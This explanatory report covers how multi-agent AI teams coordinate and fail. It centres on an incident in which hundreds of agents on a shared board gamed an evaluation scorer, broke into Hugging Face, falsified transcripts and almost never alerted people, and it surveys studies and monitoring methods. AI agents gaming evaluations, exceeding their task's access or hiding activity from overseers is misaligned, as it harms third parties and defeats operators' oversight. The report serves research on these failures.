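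D looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited a while before putting in an emergency copy. D announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its own copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and promised not to make changes itself.

The countdown worked much like a lease, except that the agents hadn't agreed on a time limit in advance. B's response was just as important, because if B had come back and insisted on its old rights, the two agents could have kept overwriting each other's work.

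#### An ignored HOLD

In another case, an agent asked others to leave a shared code repository alone while it prepared a job. Someone changed the repository anyway, so the job was about to run the wrong thing. The agent decided to change it back and post a VETO.

The agent suspected whoever made the change was reckless or malicious. Anthropic's agents with conflicting instructions had also assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. But an agent might break a HOLD because it hasn't read the message, and reversing its work could start a cycle of changes like the one between Cursor's planners.

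Some agents obeyed a HOLD even when others did not. One noted that many agents were violating a HOLD and that the queue was probably overloaded, but decided to keep waiting. When nothing enforces a rule, the agents that follow it may lose time to those that don't.

#### Forty seconds to object

One agent made a risky proposal and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, saw no veto and proceeded.

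The right length for a veto window depends on how often agents read the board and how many of them could spot the problem. Suppose each agent reads it once every ten minutes, at a time unrelated to when the others do. This invented example gives the following chances that someone reads the proposal in time:

| Time allowed for a veto | One particular agent reads it | At least one of ten agents reads it |
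|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 7% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 20% | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | Over 99% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Two minutes may be long enough if any of ten agents could spot the problem, but not if only the owner could. An agent also needs time to think and reply after reading the proposal.

Tambe's pilots had to wait for everyone to confirm. The board's rule avoids that delay, but an agent can assume the others consent when none of them has read its message.

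#### Acting under the wrong name

On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent because of a mix-up over names, and that the message had triggered an action. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, and several could have the same task, so some names differed by only one letter. Another agent pointed out that anyone could post under any name.

Some agents then began signing important messages. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages, some of which were plans or requests to hold.

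Signatures can show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was honest about its identity. They also help only if recipients check them, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Learning from agents that went silent

The board could stop agents from repeating a serious mistake. In one case, an agent volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its machine and promised to report back, but it never did. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew more worried, then concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to try the same thing.

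On the evening of 9 July, one agent gave a similar warning, telling others to abandon a risky test after all the volunteers running it had stopped posting. Seven agents had stopped posting in the previous five minutes, the most in any five-minute period over about 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the test was the cause. If it was, running the test on one agent first could have spared the others.

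False predictions could spread through the board too. The agents' machines sometimes reset in waves, and one agent thought it saw a pattern in the timing. It warned others that another wave was coming, and some brought their plans forward, but the next wave arrived much later.

### The rush into one project

Until 11 July, most agents on the board were working on several projects to fool the scorer. The break-in began as an offshoot of these projects, among agents who hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent announced a breakthrough, and another confirmed it and shared the result. The share of active agents taking part in the break-in then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

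The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If both percentages apply to that group, the number not taking part fell from about 430 to about 50. Some of the others may have joined only briefly without dropping their other work, but by late afternoon most of the board's messages were about the break-in.

Coordinators seem to have caused only a small part of the rush. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and identified one or more motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. Most agents seem to have made the same choice for similar reasons, a case of correlated choice.

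A forum had probably helped Anthropic's agents spread out when they looked for security flaws. On OpenAI's board, however, news of a breakthrough drew agents to the same project by making it seem more worthwhile to join.

Many agents specialized in different parts of the break-in, which they called "lanes", and several coordinators assigned agents to lanes, so crowding into one project did not necessarily mean duplicating work. But so many agents joined that other projects got much less attention, and the break-in did not produce the information about the scorer that most of the agents wanted.

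### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the break-in's most important coordinators. All 11 leading coordinators that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified had stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

The loss of the coordinators probably contributed to the fall, but Wijk and colleagues' account points to other causes as well:

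- Many ordinary agents stopped too, so there were fewer left to do the work.
- The break-in had produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.
- On 13 July, after activity had already fallen, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still involved.

Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many agents stopped together. They suspect an external process shut the agents down, because none of them had discussed running out of budget at that time. Unlike the board's founder, the coordinators probably had no chance to hand over their work.

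The team did not collapse completely. According to OpenAI's timeline, the intrusion continued through 12 July and into 13 July. The agent that posted the first known signed message was also an important coordinator on 13 July, so the remaining agents could still organize some of their work. An experiment would have to remove only the coordinators from one team and the same number of ordinary agents from another to separate the effect of losing coordinators from that of losing workers.

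The messages on the board outlasted the agents that wrote them, unlike the task tokens held by Xu's drones. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the signing method.

### How reliable the record is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own account of events. Its analysis may therefore have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. The researchers also can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

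Their searches included one for large joint projects and one for team structures, but they had little time to read the results of either. The episodes above are good evidence that such things happened, but not of how common they were. Wijk and colleagues don't report, for example, what share of HOLDs the agents obeyed.

The transcripts also miss just under 10% of the agents' activity on the main board, partly because machine resets erased some of it and some transcripts end early. Agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less. They falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts, but all the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot.

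Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when most actions took place. When they tested their method on actions with known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but a few were wrong by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the rush over several hours, but the errors could matter when working out which of two agents acted first.

### Failing at its own aim and causing harm

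The team had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, but it didn't need one. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had concluded from a paper about the evaluation that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

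Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. Better owners, HOLDs and vetoes would not have helped, because the mistake was in what the agents believed, not in how they divided the work. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, since many of them relied on the same paper. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others whether its answer had passed.

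The harm to Hugging Face came largely from how well the agents worked together. They shared discoveries, built on one another's work and divided up the jobs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as both a security failure and "days of sustained, coordinated work". Cotra's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), adds that the agents didn't leave the work to others and often helped when they had nothing to gain.

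Wijk and colleagues think the team reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. They find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Even so, the break-in might have been more damaging if the agents had ignored fewer HOLDs or duplicated less work.

When a search drone fails to coordinate, its team does less of what its operator wants. But OpenAI's agents were pursuing an aim their operator did not share, so how smoothly they worked together was a poor guide to whether they were doing harm. Many of them recognized that the break-in was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

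The agents' own rules occasionally limited the harm. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which had made the breakthrough that started the rush, vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent did not send the email. Such objections rarely changed what agents did.

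## Controlled tests of cooperation between language-model agents

Researchers can rerun a simulation with different rules to see which ones matter, which they can't do with a one-time event like the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), teams of language-model agents played the same game from the same starting positions, with three ways of dividing the work.

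### Four defenders and three ways to choose

Four drones defend a region of a flat arena against two or four intruders. A defender that reaches an intruder destroys it but is itself disabled, so the team can destroy four intruders only if each defender takes a different one. The defenders lose if any intruder enters the region within 40 seconds, which Ullah and colleagues call a breach.

At any moment a defender is pursuing an intruder, holding one of four stations around the region, or scouting part of the arena. It sees only a 60-degree wedge ahead and shares its sightings by radio. Once per second of game time, every agent on both sides consults Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, and ordinary control software does the flying. The game pauses while the model answers, typically for two seconds, whereas a real team would have to keep flying during that time.

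The three teams choose their tasks differently:

- In the independent team, each defender scores every task with a fixed formula. Its model can adjust the scores by picking from prepared options. The defender then takes the task with its own highest score.
- The consensus team uses the same scores as bids in an auction. The auction is CBAA, a single-task relative of CBBA, in which defenders compare bids until each task has one winner.
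- In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to everyone and sends the orders by radio. If the commander is disabled, another defender takes over.

To keep defenders from switching tasks too often, the formula penalizes each switch, and it penalizes abandoning a pursuit more heavily. In trial situations, small errors in an intruder's estimated speed never made a defender abandon a pursuit.

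Ullah and colleagues ran 900 games, testing each team from 30 starting positions under five radio conditions: a perfect link, a 30% chance of losing each exchange, the same average loss in bursts, a compromised defender that misreported an intruder's position, and a short radio range. The table leaves out the games with false reports.

| | Independent | Auction | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games breached, two intruders | 3% | 7% | 10% |
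| Games breached, four intruders | 54% | 23% | 53% |
| Checks that found a duplicate commitment, perfect radio | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks that found a duplicate commitment, short range | 48% | 27% | 3% |
| Time a known intruder had no pursuer | 42% | 13% | 14% |
| Time an intruder was out of everyone's sight | About 40% | 41% | 59% |

With two intruders, four defenders can afford to double up, and the auction made little difference. With four, it more than halved the breaches.

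The independent team's duplicates come largely from the scoring formula. Pursuing any known intruder scores 1.2 or more before deductions, and holding a station scores at most 0.55, so every defender that hears about the first intruder tends to pursue it. In one recorded game, all four defenders chased the same intruder, and later three chased one while two other intruders had no pursuer. Ullah and colleagues included this team to isolate the effect of the auction, and don't present it as the best that agents can do without one. The 68% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often language models would duplicate each other's work if they could choose freely.

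The auction is also ordinary software, and the models never negotiated with one another. Its success is evidence for using a proven protocol to coordinate language models, but not evidence that the models can cooperate by talking.

### What the short radio range changed

Defenders at their stations were 11 to 18 units apart, but in the short-range games their radios reached only 15 units. The auction team formed a single connected group in only 14% of message rounds. Defenders in different groups couldn't compare bids, so two of them could win the same intruder, as a CBBA team split in two may do every task twice. Known intruders went unpursued 29% of the time, compared with under 10% in the auction team's other games.

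Yet the team's breach rate didn't rise, at 15% with perfect radio and 13% with short range, a difference well within the margin of error. One possible reason is that with short range, the defenders spent 85% of their time scouting before they first saw an intruder, compared with 36% with perfect radio. Every defender in the simulation also received its teammates' exact positions, even when they were out of range. A real drone would lose that information along with the radio link.

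### The commander that hardly scouted

When a single model assigned all the tasks, it rarely gave two defenders the same one, but only 16 of its 39,077 assignments were to scout. Scouting would have helped the whole team. Instead, the defenders mostly held their stations and waited, so intruders spent more of their time unseen. Tambe's helicopter company had also waited, forever, when its orders named no scout, although in this test every defender had an assignment.

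The commander also depended on its orders reaching the defenders. When communication range was short, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, and the breach rate rose from 25% to 43%. The breach rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages were lost in bursts and by 12 with false reports, although the uncertainty ranges for both increases include zero. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 games. The auction team's breach rate changed by at most 5 percentage points under any condition.

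These rates cover only the first 40 seconds. Of the four-intruder games without a breach, half ended with an intruder still alive, and most of the surviving intruders were still closing in. A longer game could change how much the teams' rates differ.

### An agent leaves with tasks in its name

The defenders in Ullah and colleagues' study always knew which teammates were still flying, so they could not mistake a disabled defender's claim for one that still held. In *When the Plan Changes*, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) delayed that information.

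Their simulation has three agents. Each starts with a repair, a delivery and a small duty that it must complete whatever happens. Partway through, the team's goal changes from repairs to deliveries. The first agent to learn of the change has to tell the others, and messages take one to three steps to arrive. In one scenario, another agent joins at about step 5 and one leaves at about step 8, with its unfinished tasks still assigned to it. In another, an agent loses contact just as the goal changes and regains it about six steps later.

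Kim and colleagues ran these two scenarios only with scripted programs. Several scripts had deliberate faults, such as never passing on the news. The two scripts without deliberate faults differed mainly in the order of their steps. In the first, an agent acknowledges the new goal, adopts it and tells the others before doing any work. In the second, the agent that hears first tells everyone else before adopting the goal itself, and acknowledges it only after doing the work. The table shows how many of six runs each of these two scripts completed.

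| | Acknowledge first, 18 steps | Acknowledge first, 36 steps | Tell others first, 18 steps | Tell others first, 36 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| An agent loses contact | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A departed agent's tasks stay assigned to it until another agent claims them. Under the second routine, the surviving agent with the lowest number claims them, so the agents don't argue over who should. The worst failures happened when the only agent that knew about the new goal left before telling the others. In one such run, that agent had adopted the goal, but no agent did any work towards it.

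Losing contact was less damaging, partly because the simulation keeps every message it accepts. A message to an agent that is out of contact waits in a queue, even if the sender leaves.

The simulation also provides an ownership service, a central record of who holds each task. It transfers a task only if the current owner has left, and to only one claimant. Agents can reach it even when they can't exchange messages. When B stopped answering about place 5, A couldn't tell whether B had crashed. The ownership service removes this difficulty, the hardest part of the problem, because it always has an accurate record of who has left.

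Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't reach agreement on ownership by themselves. The scripted runs are good evidence that the order of notification and work matters, but they provide little evidence of how often a team would lose or duplicate a task if it had to infer from missed heartbeats that an agent had left.

The language-model runs used other scenarios and a very small model with 4 billion parameters. In three runs where nothing changed, three copies of the model finished 15 of 18 required tasks and completed none of the runs. When the goal did change, they finished 9 of 18. These runs are a poor test of how teams handle changing goals because the agents couldn't reliably finish the job even when the goal stayed the same.

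### Counting failures by kind

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for asking how common such failures are. The researchers closely read 150 records of language-model teams at work and drew up a list, called MAST, of 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Examples include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. The researchers then published over 1,600 labelled records from seven popular software frameworks for building such teams.

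None of MAST's 14 kinds of failure corresponds exactly to a duplicate commitment or an orphaned task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and an orchestrator (a program that directs the work), which may be one reason. Three of the 14 kinds, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own record. Separate agents also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, for instance when no agent discovers that a teammate has a useful ability.

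How often a failure occurs is also a poor measure of the harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Faulty checking was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

Labels for the cause of a failure can be unreliable when a language model assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models disagreed about why the same runs had failed, even when they used identical definitions. Many failed runs also finish without an error message that would identify the cause.

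A team's structure may be a better guide to what will go wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that one can predict a team's likely failures from its specification alone. In one of its forecasting cases, agents that criticized one another's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident forecast without checking that earlier agents had found real evidence. Ullah and colleagues' teams fit this idea, since the independent defenders duplicated pursuits and the commander neglected scouting. But three case studies and one game are limited evidence for a general rule.

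### Two programmers who can't see each other's work

*CooperBench* measures how much worse two agents do when they share a job than one agent does alone. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to an open-source program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each, and compatible, but they usually require changes to the same code. In the team version, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the agents can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and tests both features.

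Teams running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of that fall is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would put that chance at about 83%. Three features would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47% of the time. The real teams did worse than that, so adding agents seems to have made each agent less likely to succeed.

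Most models had fewer merge conflicts when their agents could message each other, but the overall success rate did not improve. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Pairs in which an agent's first message set out a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one failed run, the agents had agreed on line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use.

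The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each:

| Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents failed to exchange information or answer questions | 26% |

In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on this, but the merged code contained no such check. The partner couldn't have known, because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. Agents in successful runs made promises that were easier to check, such as naming the exact lines they would edit, and confirmed the division of work with each other.

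The 32% is a share of 50 failures, not the rate at which agents break promises. That rate can't be calculated because nobody counted the promises they kept.

### Two agents with half a map each

CooperBench mixes coordination problems with the difficulty of writing code. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that are mostly easy for one agent with all the information, and splits that information between two copies of the same model. In a maze, for example, each copy sees about half of the squares, and the two have to agree on a route by exchanging messages. The "tax" is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair.

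A pair of agents has to combine two partial descriptions through conversation, while a single agent given the whole description doesn't have to combine anything or converse. Sun and colleagues separated the effect of combining from the effect of conversation by giving both partial descriptions, unmerged, to one agent. The table shows the average scores of 11 models, where 1 is perfect.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, merged information | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
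|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent lost less than 0.05 when it had to merge the two halves. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appeared only when two agents had to work together to merge them. This is strong evidence that the models could combine the information but went wrong in the conversation.

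Sun and colleagues looked for four things in each conversation: whether every claim came from one of the two halves, whether an agent asked its partner a specific question, whether the pair wrote down a combined picture before deciding, and whether the other agent worked through the answer again. All four were more common in successful runs. At least two were missing in 67% of failed runs.

In one run, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns when it described the walls on its own map. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route based on the wrong wall positions. In another run, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall on one square, then proposed a route through that square, which it said was open. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

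The test covers only pairs and artificial puzzles, so the size of the loss may differ in larger teams or real projects. The control with both halves would also be useful in those settings, because it separates a team's difficulty with the job from its difficulty working together.

### Are the models just too weak?

On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, stronger models lost much less than weaker ones when they worked in pairs. The weakest lost about half of their score, while GPT-5's average fell from 0.994 alone to 0.932 in a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.945 to 0.869. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

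CooperBench seems to point the other way, because its better coding models had the largest gaps between the scores of one agent and two. The two small Qwen models had smaller gaps, but they scored much lower alone, so their scores had less room to fall. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear in both tests, and working in pairs lowered their scores far more on coding than on puzzles. Skill at a task therefore doesn't guarantee that two agents can do it together, and a model that coordinates well on an easy task may do badly on a demanding one.

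Both tests are also out of date for the best models. In Anthropic's 2026 game-building experiments, some models merged most of their work, though many avoided conflict by working only in their own files.

In a more recent comparison, Ullah and colleagues used Flash-Lite and, for some defenders, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model. They also tried letting each model in the auction team set the weights in the bidding formula, so that it could reduce the value of pursuing an intruder to zero.

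| Team | Games | Breached with Flash-Lite | Breached with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, more authority, four intruders | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Commander, perfect radio | 60 | 15 | 8 |
| Commander, false reports | 60 | 22 | 4 |

Some of the failures were clearly due to a weak model. But when Flash-Lite, a cheap model, could choose only from prepared options, it had 7 breaches in 30 games and did as well as a strong model with much more freedom. Both relied on the auction to prevent duplicates.

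Ullah and colleagues did not test GPT-6.1 Sol in the independent team or with short-range radios, the two settings where duplicates were common, so their study can't show whether a stronger model would have avoided them. A better model could infer more from its teammates' positions, but a defender that is out of contact still has to guess which intruder each teammate has chosen.

### Would better prompts fix it?

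Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each thing that failed conversations tended to lack. Agents had to name the source of every figure, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and rework their partner's answer before accepting it, rather than just saying "I agree".

These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 points. They recovered the most on the constraint puzzles (53%) and the least on the spatial ones (27%). Without the instruction to rework the answer, the overall recovery fell to 10%. Conversations also shortened from 18 turns to 16 on average, although each message was longer. Poor prompts therefore explain a good part of the loss in these puzzles, but most of it remained.

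General advice did much less in Kim and colleagues' final experiment. It paired one small language-model agent with two scripted partners. The model had extra help that hid pointless actions, and with it three copies could complete simple jobs where nothing changed. Kim and colleagues then tested it in four new cases where the goal changed:

| What they added | Cases completed, out of 4 |
|---|---|
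| Nothing further | 1 |
| A general reminder to coordinate | 0 |
| Advice about routes | 0 |
| Software that held back the agent's own work until it had told both partners | 4 |

The software required the agent to tell the team before moving on, the same duty Tambe had given the helicopter pilots. It didn't send the messages itself, so the model still had to choose that action. In one case, the agent without the software sent its first notice a step earlier than the agent with it, but one of its partners still hadn't heard about the new goal when time ran out. Four cases with one small model are too few to give a success rate, but the result fits Lin's experience at Cursor, where repeated prompting didn't stop agents from misusing locks.

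CooperBench also reports that improving the prompts helped only marginally. The agents couldn't see each other's copies of the code, and a better prompt couldn't give them that access. The researchers suggest that agents exchange something their partner can check, such as the exact definition of a function, and test the combined code before declaring it safe.

A prompt can help a lot when it supplies a missing fact that the model can use. In another test by Ullah and colleagues, the defenders received pictures of everything they detected, and the intruders looked like birds. GPT-6.1 Sol left the disguised intruders alone in about 60% of its decisions. After a one-sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds, the rate fell to 25% when the model was the commander and to zero in the auction team. With the same warning, Flash-Lite as commander still left 42% of the disguised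 intruders alone.

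## Signals that would reveal a coordination failure

To catch a coordination failure as it happens, an operator has to combine the agents' logs, because each log can look correct by itself. Many failures show up in simple counts of which agents hold which tasks. Others appear only when a monitor compares what agents report with what they are doing.

### What to record

Most of what an operator needs is a log of each time an agent claims a task, renews its claim, releases the task, hands it to another agent or completes it. Each entry should give the time, the agent and the task. Refused requests and the reasons for handoffs are also worth recording. Refused requests show which agents are waiting for which others, and the reasons for handoffs show whether one change of plan caused another.

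*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller record for language-model agents that delegate work to one another. It lists both agents, the result one wants from the other, and terms such as permissions, budget, timing and a test for completion. The commitment begins as a request and becomes binding when the other agent accepts. It ends normally only when the requesting agent has checked the evidence that the work is done.

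The record also helped the agents do their jobs. On Claw-Eval, a test that deliberately makes some tools fail, teams running GPT-5.4 scored 72.8 with the full system and 56.6 after Nguyen and colleagues removed the part that tracks each commitment's stage.

### Five measurements from one log

In this invented log, the four drones are searching for the hiker again. A claim is a lease that expires after three minutes unless the drone renews it. Places 5 and 6 lie in the narrow valley, so a drone must reserve both before it flies in.

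| Time | Drone | Event | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A, B, C, D | Claim | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Search begins |
| 1:00 | A | Handoff to B | 1 | B is closer |
| 1:00 | B | Handoff to C | 2 | B has taken place 1 |
| 2:00 | B | Completion | 1 | |
| 2:00 | C | Renewal | 3 | Still searching |
| 2:00 | D | Completion | 4 | |
| 3:00 | A | Claim | 5 | |
| 3:00 | D | Claim | 6 | |
| 3:30 | B | Claim | 3 | No renewal received |
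| 4:00 | A | Refused request | 6 | D holds it |
| 4:00 | D | Refused request | 5 | A holds it |

Two messages went missing. C never heard that it had been given place 2, and B never heard that C had renewed its claim on place 3. By 4:30, the combined log gives these results:

| Measurement | Result at 4:30 | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Live holders of each unfinished place | None for place 2, two for place 3, one each for 5 and 6 | An orphaned task and a duplicate commitment |
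| Cycles of waiting | A waits for D, and D waits for A | A deadlock |
| Reassignments per completed place | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Possible churn, if the figure keeps rising |
| Further reassignments triggered by each one | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | A short chain that has ended |
| Pairs of drones making the same choice | 1 of 6, or 17% | No sign of correlated choice |

A live holder is an agent whose claim has not expired and who has not released, handed over or completed the task. A task that no agent has ever claimed also has no holder, but it is only waiting to be claimed. Place 2 is an orphan because the team's list still shows it as C's. The length of the problem also matters, since drones in an auction may briefly hold the same task while their lists update. Ullah and colleagues tracked both problems in their defence game.

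A program can find deadlocks by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs, then looking for a loop. A loop proves that the agents are stuck if each needs exactly what it has asked for. An agent that would accept something else may still be able to proceed. The arrows must also be current, because outdated ones can show a loop that no longer exists. Leases break a deadlock only if the waiting agents stop renewing them, and agents that keep renewing can wait forever.

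The number of reassignments per completed task needs to be compared with the team's usual level, because a team in a fast-changing area may have good reasons to reassign often. If the number rises while new tasks arrive at the same rate, the agents are probably spending more of their effort changing plans.

The fourth measurement shows whether cascades will die out. If each reassignment triggers *R* more on average, one initial reassignment leads to a total of

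*1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)*

when *R* is below one. The total is 2 reassignments at an *R* of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Above one, a chain can keep growing until the team runs out of tasks or agents to reshuffle.

To estimate *R*, the average number of reassignments that each reassignment triggers, an operator should take the reassignments from one short period and count all those they trigger, including any that happen after the period ends. If ten reassignments in one minute trigger 15 in the next, *R* is 1.5 and the cascade is growing. The operator should not average over a finished chain of *n* reassignments. Another reassignment triggered each one except the first, so that average is always *(n − 1)/n*, which is below one even if the cascade was growing for most of its length.

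Similarity can be measured by comparing the drones' latest choices, meaning the last place each one claimed, renewed or requested in the log. Only B and C match, which is one of the six pairs, or about 17%. Random choice among the four unfinished places would make a pair match 25% of the time, so the duplicate at place 3 looks like the result of a lost message. By contrast, when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name, at least 35% of all pairs matched, while random choice among 30 tasks would give about 3%. High similarity is harmless if the task really needs many agents.

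Databases and operating systems routinely look for cycles of waiting, and checking that a lock has only one holder is also standard. Epidemiologists use a figure like *R* to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Using *R* for reassignments, counting reassignments per completed task, and treating similarity as an alarm are proposals based on the earlier cases, and none of the three has an established alarm level for agent teams.

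### How long to wait for a silent agent

A heartbeat shows that an agent is running, while a lease renewal shows that it still claims a particular task. The lapsed lease revealed that place 2 had no drone. C's heartbeats would not have revealed this, because C was flying and sending messages throughout the log.

The hard part is choosing how long to wait. Suppose 100 drones each send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and 10% of heartbeats are lost at random. The team reassigns a drone's task after *k* missed heartbeats in a row. Each drone sends 360 heartbeats an hour, so the team wrongly reassigns about *100 × 360 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ* tasks an hour. The table also shows what happens if each drone spends two minutes of every hour behind a hill that blocks its radio.

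| Timeout | False takeovers per hour, random losses only | False takeovers per hour, with the hill | Average wait after a real crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 320 | 410 | 15 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 32 | 130 | 25 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.03 | 100 | 55 seconds |
| 5 minutes | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Almost 5 minutes |

A one-minute timeout works well when message losses are scattered, but bursts of losses can cause drones to take over tasks from others that are still working. If one drone crashes each hour, a five-minute timeout leaves one task idle for about five minutes. A one-minute timeout saves four of those minutes but causes 100 needless takeovers. The better choice depends on whether delay or duplication does more harm.

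A drone can prevent some duplicates by stopping work slightly before its lease runs out, in case its clock runs slow. It should count the lease as renewed only once it receives an acknowledgement. C would then have left place 3 by 3:00, before B claimed it. However, a healthy drone with a bad radio would also stop working.

Language-model agents may spend minutes generating text, so a short timeout would often cause their tasks to be reassigned while they are still working. The software that runs the model can send heartbeats during this time, but these show only that the software is running. They can continue when the agent is stuck or has forgotten the task, much as e-pucks with dead motors kept flashing.

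Some robot teams therefore monitor progress on their tasks. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes an earlier system called ALLIANCE, in which robots become "impatient" when a critical task isn't advancing. A robot that keeps failing at its task becomes more likely to give it up. Other designs make heartbeats easier to compare. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* describes a swarm that flashes in unison, like some fireflies, so that a faulty robot stands out.

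### Making a late holder's writes fail

A timeout cannot guarantee that the agent that previously held a task has stopped working on it, but numbered grants limit the damage if it hasn't. Each time a lock service assigns a task, it gives the agent a number higher than any it has issued for that task before. The agent must include this number with every write to the shared file, and the file store refuses writes with an out-of-date number.

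Suppose agent A gets grant 7 for a file and spends ten minutes generating text. Its lease runs out, and agent B gets grant 8 and writes a new version. When A tries to save its changes, the store rejects them because they carry the old number, 7. A can then read B's version and decide whether any of its own work is still useful.

If the store learns about grant 8 only from B's first write, A can still slip in a change before then. The lock service can close this gap by telling the store about each new grant before B starts work. (Engineers usually call the numbers fencing tokens, though they don't stand for tasks as the tokens of Xu's drones did.)

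Numbered grants would also have stopped Cursor's early agents from writing without a lock, because the store could have rejected any write without a valid number. They don't prevent duplicate work, because A has already spent ten minutes on the file. They also don't help with actions that bypass any store able to reject them. A drone with an old grant can still fly to place 3, and an agent can still send an email unless the mail system checks its grant.

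When the agent that owned an item on OpenAI's message board went silent, another agent used a countdown before replacing the item. A numbered grant of ownership would have let the store refuse any later changes from the old owner, instead of relying on the old owner not to make any.

### Watching what teammates do

Kaminka and Tambe's monitor for the simulated helicopter pilots infers each pilot's plan from its movements and raises an alarm if teammates seem to be following different plans. In their preliminary count, over 30% of reported failures seemed to involve broken relationships between agents, such as a disagreement about the plan.

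An agent's movements often fit more than one plan. A helicopter that has landed may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order to halt. The monitor can assume the combination of plans in which the agents agree most, which avoids false alarms but may miss real failures. If it assumes the combination in which they disagree most, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms.

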